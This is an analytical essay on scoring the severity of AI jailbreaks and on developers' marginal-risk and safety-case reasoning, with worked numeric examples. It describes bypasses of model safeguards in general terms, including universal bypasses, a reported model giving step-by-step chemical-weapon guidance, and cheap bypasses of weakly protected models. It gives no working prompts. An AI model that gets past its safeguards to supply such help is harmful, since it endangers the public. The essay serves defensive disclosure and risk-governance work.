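Log4Shell is still dangerous. Its CVSS score remains 10.0, and *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) warns that it will be a threat until every vulnerable copy of Log4j is protected. Unlike CVSS, which grades the flaw itself, CJS grades what a bypass adds. The zero applies only to finding the flaw. If a bypassed model could break into thousands of unpatched servers much faster than existing attack tools, scorers would have to grade that ability separately.

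### Two invented bypasses

To keep the arithmetic simple, this version of the scale scores each axis from 0 to 4. Totals of 1–4 correspond to CJS-1, 5–8 to CJS-2, 9–12 to CJS-3 and 13–16 to CJS-4. These points and cut-offs are illustrative, not Anthropic's own.

The "phone bypass" is a short prompt, already popular online, that removes every refusal from a small model that runs on a phone. The model will then attempt any attack, but it produces nothing that free hacking tools don't provide.

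The "expert bypass" works on a model as capable as Mythos 5. After weeks of skilled prompting, a research team gets the model to find one type of flaw that no other model can find. The team tells only the developer.

| | Phone bypass | Expert bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | – | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | – | 1 |
| Discoverability | – | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 6 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 |

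The phone bypass is universal and leaves the phone model about as unsafe as a model can be, but it gives attackers nothing new. The expert bypass gives them a lot, although it is narrow. If somebody leaked the expert bypass, its discoverability score would rise to 4 and its total to 10, which is CJS-3. The scorers could also raise its score if one of the flaws found with it was in software that banks or hospitals depend on.

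Suppose the phone model is slightly more useful to novices than the free tools, so that capability gain is 1. The other three axes, which nobody scored before, each add 4. The total is 13, so a single point of capability gain moves the bypass from the bottom level to the top. Scorers will often disagree about whether a small gain is zero, and on this version of the scale the rating would depend almost entirely on that judgment.

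### Whether adding the scores makes sense

Expected harm is a product (N × b × u × H), so adding scores looks like a mistake. But logarithms turn a product into a sum:

log(N × b × u × H) = log N + log b + log u + log H

Adding the scores works if each point on an axis represents multiplication by a fixed amount. Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit" suggests that it intends this. The zero rule is also consistent with this reading, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. A sum doesn't behave that way, so the scale needs a separate rule for a bypass that adds no capability.

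The equal weights are a bigger problem. Suppose each level of the simplified scale, which covers four points, is four times as serious as the one below. Each point then multiplies seriousness by about 1.4, so going from slight help for novices (1) to expert-level help with severe consequences (4) multiplies it by only 2.8. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, u alone differed by a factor of 200. Equal weights would also make the phone bypass, at 13 points, about 11 times as serious as the expert bypass, at 6. That could be true if enormous numbers of people used the phone bypass to do harm, but scorers should require evidence of that.

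Giving capability gain more points than the other axes would help. Scorers' discretion can correct only half of the problem, because they may raise the expert bypass's score but may not lower the phone bypass's score. This restriction is sensible because a developer will be tempted to play down bypasses of its own model. However, it causes some false alarms, and if there are too many, staff may stop treating CJS-4 as urgent.

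### What a zero leaves out

A capability gain score of zero means that a bypass gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't measure how much of the safeguard failed, which is what worried the administration in June. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the capability gain was zero or very close to it. A score of zero would have ended the scoring before anyone rated breadth, even though the two sides were arguing about what else the technique could be used to do.

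The best defence of the rule is that other tests measure the barrier better. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost of breaking each model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 54 models, how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. These are estimates of b, and one reported bypass adds little to them.

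This defence works only if the scorers have tried the technique on something hard. People who report bypasses have good reasons to keep their demonstrations harmless. They may not want to create a real weapon, and probing for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use. A developer that wanted a low score could grade only the demonstration it received.

After a year of reviewing submissions, the testing group 0DIN reported that people reuse the same technique for drugs, weapons, biological threats and copyrighted material. Before recording a score of zero, a developer should therefore try the technique on a private set of tasks that weaker models are known to fail. A zero would then be evidence about the technique as well as the demonstration. Developers should also repeat the test when they release a stronger model, because the same technique may give access to dangerous capabilities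 that the older model lacked.

### Who does the grading

The developer is the obvious party to grade a bypass because it has the model, the logs and the original report, but a high grade embarrasses it. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe this conflict of interest in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate any bypass that succeeded. They may also fear that acknowledging a report will create a record that someone could use against them in court.

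The rule against lowering a score gives limited protection, because the developer also chooses the initial scores. For example, Anthropic's statement that it had seen no critical bypass of Fable 5 relies on Anthropic's own grading.

Outsiders can check a grade against a published scale if they can see the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, the developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include such cases in published statistics. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the developer could still act on its own judgement in an emergency, and if it habitually graded too low, the statistics would eventually show it. FAR.AI tests models for developers and might gain work from more outside review, but the conflict of interest it describes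 is real.

### Lessons from software flaws

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and they have mainly learned that they can't decide what to fix first from a severity score alone. CVSS reflects how bad a flaw is and how easy it would be to exploit, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. A flaw with a score of 7 that criminals use every day may be more urgent than a flaw with a score of 10 on a machine that no attacker can reach.

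Other systems supply what CVSS leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, using EPSS can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

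The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood in one number, since its last two axes measure how easily an attack could happen. This makes it more informative than a pure severity score but harder to interpret. A CJS-2 could be a grave bypass that only one research team knows about or a minor one that is widely used. Publishing the four scores alongside the level would distinguish these cases. None of the axes measures whether attackers are already using the bypass, although Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of what would trigger its fastest response.

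The score also doesn't depend on where the model is running. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass matters far more for a model that can operate a company's live systems than for a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't assess every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. The newsletter says most probably won't, because most companies never adjusted CVSS scores for their own systems.

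### Rewards and disclosure

Anthropic paid more for broader bypasses before it had a scale for scoring their severity. In February 2025 it challenged the public to get past a new set of filters and have a model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered using different bypasses, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single universal bypass. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams, one of which had found a universal bypass, shared $55,000.

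Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers standing rewards for universal bypasses of the company's stronger safeguards. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them from discussing bypasses without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI has a similar agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it is unclear whether someone who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models may tell all of those companies.

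Anthropic's programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters has very different terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a bypass without an NDA, report it to other developers and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown rather than to the level of risk, since biological weapons are at least as serious a risk.

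Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes, so researchers who find one may have nobody to report it to. Google argues that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI a universal bypass in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. He says the email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

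Some secrecy is necessary because publishing an unfixed bypass moves it from the bottom of the discoverability axis to the top. This argument is much weaker once the developer has fixed the bypass, so it supports a temporary embargo rather than permanent secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

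They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and pay the finder. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

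If a clearinghouse tied rewards to CJS levels, it could pay a researcher less for the same discovery because they had responsibly kept it secret. Secrecy lowers a bypass's discoverability score, and so possibly its level. Payments should instead depend on capability gain and breadth, and discoverability should determine only how quickly the developer must act.

### What each level should trigger

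In its June outline, Anthropic made a specific promise only about the gravest bypasses. It will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms how severe they are, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A fuller schedule might look like this:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the technique, try it on harder tasks and test it again on the next model |
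| CJS-1 | Fix it in a routine filter update |
| CJS-2 | Set a deadline for the fix and tell other affected developers |
| CJS-3 | Start the fix immediately, search the logs for earlier use and tell the government |
| CJS-4 | Block the technique at once, even if this blocks many harmless requests, and suspend the affected service if blocking fails |

Under this schedule, a developer would withdraw a model only if the bypass was critical and a stricter filter could not contain it. Amazon's bypass, which rates CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence, would have led to more testing. If the harder tasks had then revealed a large capability gain, the bypass would have received a higher rating and a stronger response.

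Governments have not agreed to any such schedule. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of "significant" bypasses, but it has not said which level counts as significant. It is also not settled what happens when officials and a developer score the same bypass differently, as they surely would have in June.

### Biology and other developers

Biology has no close equivalent of the CJS scale. The nearest is 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which scores techniques from 0 to 10, based partly on how many models they work on and how easily people can redirect them to other topics. Its tests cover nerve agents, anthrax, illegal drugs, copying from *Harry Potter* and censorship about Tiananmen Square. To qualify for a reward in the anthrax test, an answer must score at least 70% on an automated check for relevant technical content. But an answer could pass without adding anything to what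 a textbook provides, so passing is weaker evidence of danger than a high capability gain.

Copying the CJS axes unchanged would not work well for biology either. Testers can run an exploit on a practice machine to see if it works, but they can't safely make a pathogen to check a model's instructions. Ease of weaponization would have to cover laboratory work as well as skill at prompting, since laboratory work was the obstacle for most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest BioTIER as one standard that a biology scale could draw on.

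Developers have moved further towards a common scale for cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit, and its director told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The members already have an arrangement for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, including bypasses (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing*). In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's axes. The proposal matters partly because the Forum includes OpenAI and Meta, which were not among the partners Anthropic named in June.

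Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to run the scale, because people will always be suspicious of one owned by the companies it is used to grade. It favours OWASP, a nonprofit that is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, but so are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and their involvement would make it easier to merge the two systems.

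Whoever runs the scale will have to define "widely available", because the zero rule depends on it. Scorers would need to decide whether an ability counts as widely available if a rival's model has it only after someone bypasses that model's safeguards too. Kimi K3.1 Pro raises a more immediate problem, because it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests and anyone can now download it. As a result, even a universal bypass of Fable 5 might score much lower on capability gain than it would have in June.

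## Comparing a model with what is already available

Under the CJS scale, a bypass scores zero if attackers gain nothing new from it. Developers apply the same reasoning to whole releases, arguing that offering a capability adds little harm if people can already get it elsewhere.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 3% chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools, and a new model would raise that to 4%. After the release, the absolute risk is 40 expected attacks and the marginal risk is 10. In the formula for expected harm, u is the increase in each person's chance (here, 4% − 3% = 1%), so changing the baseline changes u.

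In full, the argument runs:

1. What counts against a release is the harm that would not have happened without it.
2. People who want to do harm can already get the same help from another source.
3. If the developer held its model back, they would use that source instead.
4. So the release adds little harm, and holding the model back would deprive legitimate users of it for almost no benefit.

Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it defended Fable 5 in June. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and a developer can get them wrong. Courts do not always accept premise 1, even though it sounds obvious. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could say that its own neglect made no difference,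 yet some courts would hold all five liable.

### From web search to rival models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology such as web search, into the debate about open models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework asks researchers to identify a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, produce evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was, so it could have been small, but the research didn't show that it was.

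The US standards agency NIST adopted the idea in its voluntary guidance on misuse. Its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, released a first draft for comment in August 2024. The institute's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), clarified what marginal risk means and why it matters, as ExecutiveGov reported, and added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* showed no final version by December 2025. CSIS recommends a similar approach, which asks what risk the model adds to the tools an actor already has.

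Meanwhile, companies had started comparing their models with one another's. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly assessed risk relative to competitors' models.

Comparisons with the status quo are common in other industries. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparisons with a careless competitor are uncommon, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

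### One model, four baselines

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The table compares its July 2026 result on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with four things an attacker might have used instead.

| Baseline | What it offers an attacker | What K3 appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Information only; a human expert needs about 20 hours for the attack | A tool that attacks by itself and finished once in ten attempts |
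| Best open-weight model in June (GLM-5.2) | Reaches step 11 on average | Six more steps |
| Leading hosted models, safeguards off | Reach step 28.5 on average | Nothing |
| Leading hosted models, safeguards on | Depends on how often the safeguards fail | Anything from nothing to a great deal |

K3 automated a day or two of expert work, but it was far behind models already on the market. A critic of the release could truthfully cite the first fact, and a defender the second.

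The most capable hosted models finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, or about 65%. If their safeguards, when switched on, let through 1% of attempts, an attacker's chance per attempt is 0.65 × 0.01 = 0.65%. K3's chance was about 10%, which makes it roughly 15 times as useful to the attacker. The two would be equally useful if the safeguards let through about 15% of attempts (0.10 / 0.65). K3 therefore added a lot if the hosted models' safeguards were strong and nothing if they were poor, but the July assessment did not measure those safeguards. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, whereas someone with a universal bypass would get through nearly every time.

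For a public release, the most useful baseline is the best option that attackers could realistically have used, taking into account the difficulty of getting past any safeguards. That rules out hosted models with their safeguards off, since only selected partners can use those. Developers should be especially careful when comparing published capability scores, because most come from tests with the safeguards off. Those scores may support a claim that "other models can already do this" even when the public can't obtain that capability.

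The best option already available also depends on the attacker. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. This comparison shows a large gain over a search engine but doesn't measure the gain over last year's models. An experienced virologist would probably gain much less than a novice from either a leading model or an older one.

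### When attackers do not simply switch

Premise 3 can fail even if the baseline is right and a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a developer to relax its own safeguards without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

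Suppose a developer's model and a rival's both have a u of 0.01, but the rival's safeguards let through 90% of attempts and the developer's let through 1%. Of 1,000 attackers, 800 use the rival's model and 200 stay with the developer's because they know it better. The expected number of harmful events is 800 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 7.22. If the developer copies the rival's safeguards, the total rises by about a quarter, to 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 9. Relaxing the safeguards would add no expected harm only if all 1,000 attackers had already switched to the rival's model.

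The argument that someone else already offers a similar model applies mainly to deliberate misuse. It is weaker for accidents, because the victims are often ordinary users who never chose the riskier model. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or worsens someone's delusions, a second chatbot with the same fault harms a second group of people. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, would roughly double the probability of such an event compared with one, and that escaped models might also make each other worse.

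A developer also has to know what its rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle with this even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections before it knew whether the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. Overestimating a rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards both make relaxing one's own safeguards look harmless, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to make both mistakes. Independent tests such as AISI's and FAR.AI's have since made the comparison easier, although they cover few models and few kinds of harm.

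### What the companies' policies allow

Three leading developers have written rivals' behaviour into their safety policies, in quite different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision as soon as it appeared. Staying more protective than the other developer is a weak requirement, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The requirement not to raise overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI judges its own compliance.

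Anthropic has changed its position several times. Williams and colleagues trace the idea to the company's 2023 policy, which allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also had a general commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

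Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July version (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

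The new text covers decisions to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, and has no clause about lowering a particular safeguard. If Anthropic justifies such a decision partly by marginal risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve. These requirements are procedural and set no limit on the risk itself. But Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do.

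Competitors' conduct can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows staff judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable to consider its safeguards, how widely Google will release it, past incidents, and what other public models offer. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker protection against theft of the weights if the protection matches what others give similar models. The framework does not require Google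 to announce such a judgement or to stay ahead of its rivals.

| Policy | What a rival's conduct can affect | Main conditions | Baseline for dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival | Tools available in 2021 (biological and chemical help for novices) |
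| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high | Publish the comparison; board and trust approve if it plays a major role | For example, the best AI models of 2023 (novel biological and chemical weapons) |
| Google, April 2026 | Whether remaining risk is acceptable | None specific to rivals | A world without generative AI |

All three companies use a fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, at least for biological and chemical weapons. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen will still cross OpenAI's threshold in 2030, even if every rival's model offers the same help. But once a model crosses the threshold, a company can accept weaker protection if its rivals' protection has weakened.

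### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, contains a comparison that looks similar but serves a different purpose. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the company foresees no materially different route to serious harm, the new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk, but it must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error.

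The company may then skip the independent outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report on the model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Once the developer had shown that Opus, the largest, was safe, it could apply similar safeguards to the smaller models and avoid repeating much of the work.

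The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must also know the model's design and safeguards in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, the reference will mostly be one of the company's own models, and a careless rival's model would rarely qualify. If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

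The provision therefore reduces testing but does not excuse weaker safeguards. The code is more permissive about theft. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies judge their security against openly available models, which makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equivalent is free to download. They find it less clear whether companies may make the same comparison when choosing safeguards against misuse.

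### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk from the best model already available. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next, so the increases compound. If each release adds the full 10%, ten releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, an increase of about 160%.

This is the ratchet objection to marginal risk. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, and report that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". Competition speeds up the process, since a single company might need years to make ten releases, but five companies that each release two models a year would need only one. The increases also grow in absolute terms. If the original level is 1, the tenth release adds 0.24, more than twice as much as the first, though each release adds only 10% to the level before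 it.

The objection assumes that defences do not improve. If software companies used the new models to repair their products and so cut the risk by 9% between releases, each 10% increase would only return the risk to its earlier level. A developer who relies on this should show that defences are improving that fast, because otherwise the ratchet works as described.

An absolute ceiling would stop the climb. With a limit of 1.5, developers could make four releases, reaching 1.46, and would have to hold back the fifth or protect it better. But such a ceiling is hard to measure against, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on their absolute probability, whereas testers can compare two models fairly easily. A ceiling that only one company observes also does little about misuse once its rivals have passed it. Anthropic abandoned its earlier approach for this reason.

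Developers could instead fix the date of the baseline, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some thresholds. The tenth release would then show an increase of 160% rather than 10%, making the trend obvious. But a fixed baseline gradually stops reflecting the alternatives an attacker has. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 shows how far the danger has risen since then, but is a poor guide to how much one more release would add today.

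Counting cumulative risk combines the two. Each developer would report its increase over the current baseline, and someone would add up the increases and compare the total with an agreed limit. No single company can do this, because it doesn't control or fully see the others' releases, so the job would probably fall to a regulator. The EU code already has one partial check on the ratchet. A new reference model must have passed a full assessment, so a company apparently can't justify its next model by comparing it with one that skipped parts of the assessment.

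### The least guarded capable model

Risk can also rise suddenly. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that everyone's security depends heavily on the worst-protected advanced model available. In its July 2026 tests of four models, finding a universal bypass cost from $58 to an estimated $14,000 or more. For the two with the weakest safeguards, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable bypasses, some built from parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

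These costs do not measure how much an attacker gains by breaking the safeguards. Attackers have reason to look for the model with the highest b × u, which is the least guarded model still capable enough for their purpose.

Suppose one model is well protected, with b = 0.01 and u = 0.02, and a rival's model is half as capable but poorly protected, with b = 0.9 and u = 0.01. If 1,000 attackers each choose the model that gives them the better chance of causing harm, they all use the rival's model and cause 9 expected harmful events. Making the first model ten times harder to bypass would not change that number, because nobody is attacking it. If the rival adopted the first model's safeguards instead, the attackers would switch to the first model, and the expected number of harmful events would fall to 0.2.

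A developer with strong safeguards could therefore prevent more harm by helping others improve theirs than by perfecting its own. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence already in use at another company, and it has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on those defences. Governments could require the AI services they buy to meet this standard. The standard would do less to prevent hacking now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

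The developer could also relax filters that block only what attackers can get freely elsewhere, as Anthropic hopes to do for low-risk cybersecurity requests. It has to make this comparison separately for each capability. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 was about hacking, so it is no reason for Anthropic to loosen Fable 5's biology filters.

Rivals' poor safeguards do not justify a developer weakening its own when its model is more capable than any less protected one. In the example, if the developer of the well-protected model reduced its safeguards to the rival's level, all 1,000 attackers would switch to the more capable model, and the expected number of harmful events would rise from 9 to 18.

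## Choosing who gets access to a model

After estimating what its model can do, how well the safeguards hold and what attackers could use instead, a developer still has to decide who may use the model and justify that decision. Several British industries present this kind of justification as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where people will use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI.

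### What a safety case can argue

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restraints. In the other three, the developer accepts that it could. A control argument relies on outside measures such as monitoring, a trustworthiness argument on the model behaving as intended even when people try to bypass its refusals, and a deference argument on trusted AI advisers that vouch for the model. Developers of hosted models mostly combine control and trustworthiness into a single argument that the safeguards will hold, called a safeguards argument here.

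An inability argument takes several steps:

1. A red team, experts who play the attacker, lists ways to cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted model.
2. The team designs test tasks that the model would have to manage for any of those plans to work.
3. Testers train the model on the tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and it still fails.
4. The developer argues that nothing likely to change after release, such as better software tools around the model, would let it succeed.

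A failed filter barely affects an inability argument, because testers assume from the start that nothing restrains the model. The earlier model A has such low capability that it would cause only 0.1 expected harmful events even if every attempt got through, so a new bypass every week would make almost no difference unless one revealed an ability the testers had missed. Better elicitation more often threatens the argument, because the red team is unlikely to think of every strategy or build the best possible tools.

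A safeguards argument depends on b, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Model B would be expected to cause 20 events without safeguards and 0.2 if b is 0.01. A universal bypass that spreads would defeat the argument for releasing the model, while a narrow bypass weakens it only to the extent that it raises b. Clymer and colleagues point out that evaluators may spend less effort looking for bypasses than users collectively do after release, so a safeguards argument that was sound at release can fail later. They want auditors to keep checking safety cases and revoke approval if new evidence undermines them. They also want regulators to review a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it.

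Anthropic could justify releasing Fable 5 only by arguing that its safeguards would prevent misuse. It clearly could not argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, because Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5. Officials were therefore right to treat Amazon's bypass of the safeguards as at least some evidence against the release.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted this change. Developers would at first rely on inability arguments, which have fairly well-established methods, but would lose them as models crossed dangerous thresholds. They would then need arguments that nobody had tested in the real world, at a time when mistakes would do more harm. One model may also need different arguments for different harms, for example that it is unable to help create new biological weapons and that safeguards prevent people from using it for hacking.

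### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most developers set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 developers, finds that most of their policies describe capabilities that would pose severe risk and call for comparing test results with those descriptions.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

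The table in Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and autonomy for serious sabotage, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to check the decision against.

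Capability thresholds concern u and H, the added chance of harm and its severity. They take little account of how many people will use the model or how well its filters work. A risk threshold limits the whole product, N × b × u × H. Clymer and colleagues use such a threshold when they define a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe during a given period is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. They would set a lower acceptable probability for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does with a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity.

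A limit of 0.1% is very strict for a capable model. If each harmful event from model B counted as a catastrophe, b could be no higher than 0.00005, or one attempt in 20,000 (1,000 × 0.00005 × 0.02 = 0.001). Testers could hardly confirm such a low rate against attackers who keep changing their methods.

Capability thresholds have a practical advantage for developers, who can test for a capability before they have built the safeguards and so get early warning. But a threshold only marks when they need protection, and they still have to decide how much is enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague", because it sounds like the right requirement at any level of capability. The criticism is fair, because although OpenAI rightly evaluates how likely severe harm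 is with its safeguards in place, it names no level that would be too high. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Under the current policy, it instead reports the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make that judgement.

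Thresholds also have to allow for uncertain test results. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. In effect, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked that level of capability. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker than finding that the model has it, but it is a sensible point to add safeguards, since waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model unprotected.

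### A worked example

Suppose model B's developer is choosing between a public release and restricted access. As before, the public version faces 1,000 ill-intentioned attempts over the period, with b = 0.01 and u = 0.02. Now there is also a 5% chance that somebody finds a universal bypass and it spreads, which would raise b to 0.9. These numbers are all invented.

| Release | Calculation | Expected harmful events |
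|---|---|---|
| Public, no universal bypass | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Public, 5% chance of a universal bypass that stays open | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 18 | 1.09 |
| Public, same chance, but the developer closes the bypass within a tenth of the period | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.98 | 0.29 |
| Restricted, ten ill-intentioned users, b = 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.1 |

The figure of 18 events applies only if the bypass works the whole time. If it works a tenth of the time, there are 1.8 events in that tenth and 0.18 in the rest, or 1.98 in all.

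If the developer can't close a universal bypass, the small chance of one accounts for more than four fifths of the expected harm. A developer that reported only its filter's usual failure rate would leave out most of the risk. Restricted access has the lowest total expected harm, even though its safeguards are much weaker, because few of the people who get the model want to misuse it.

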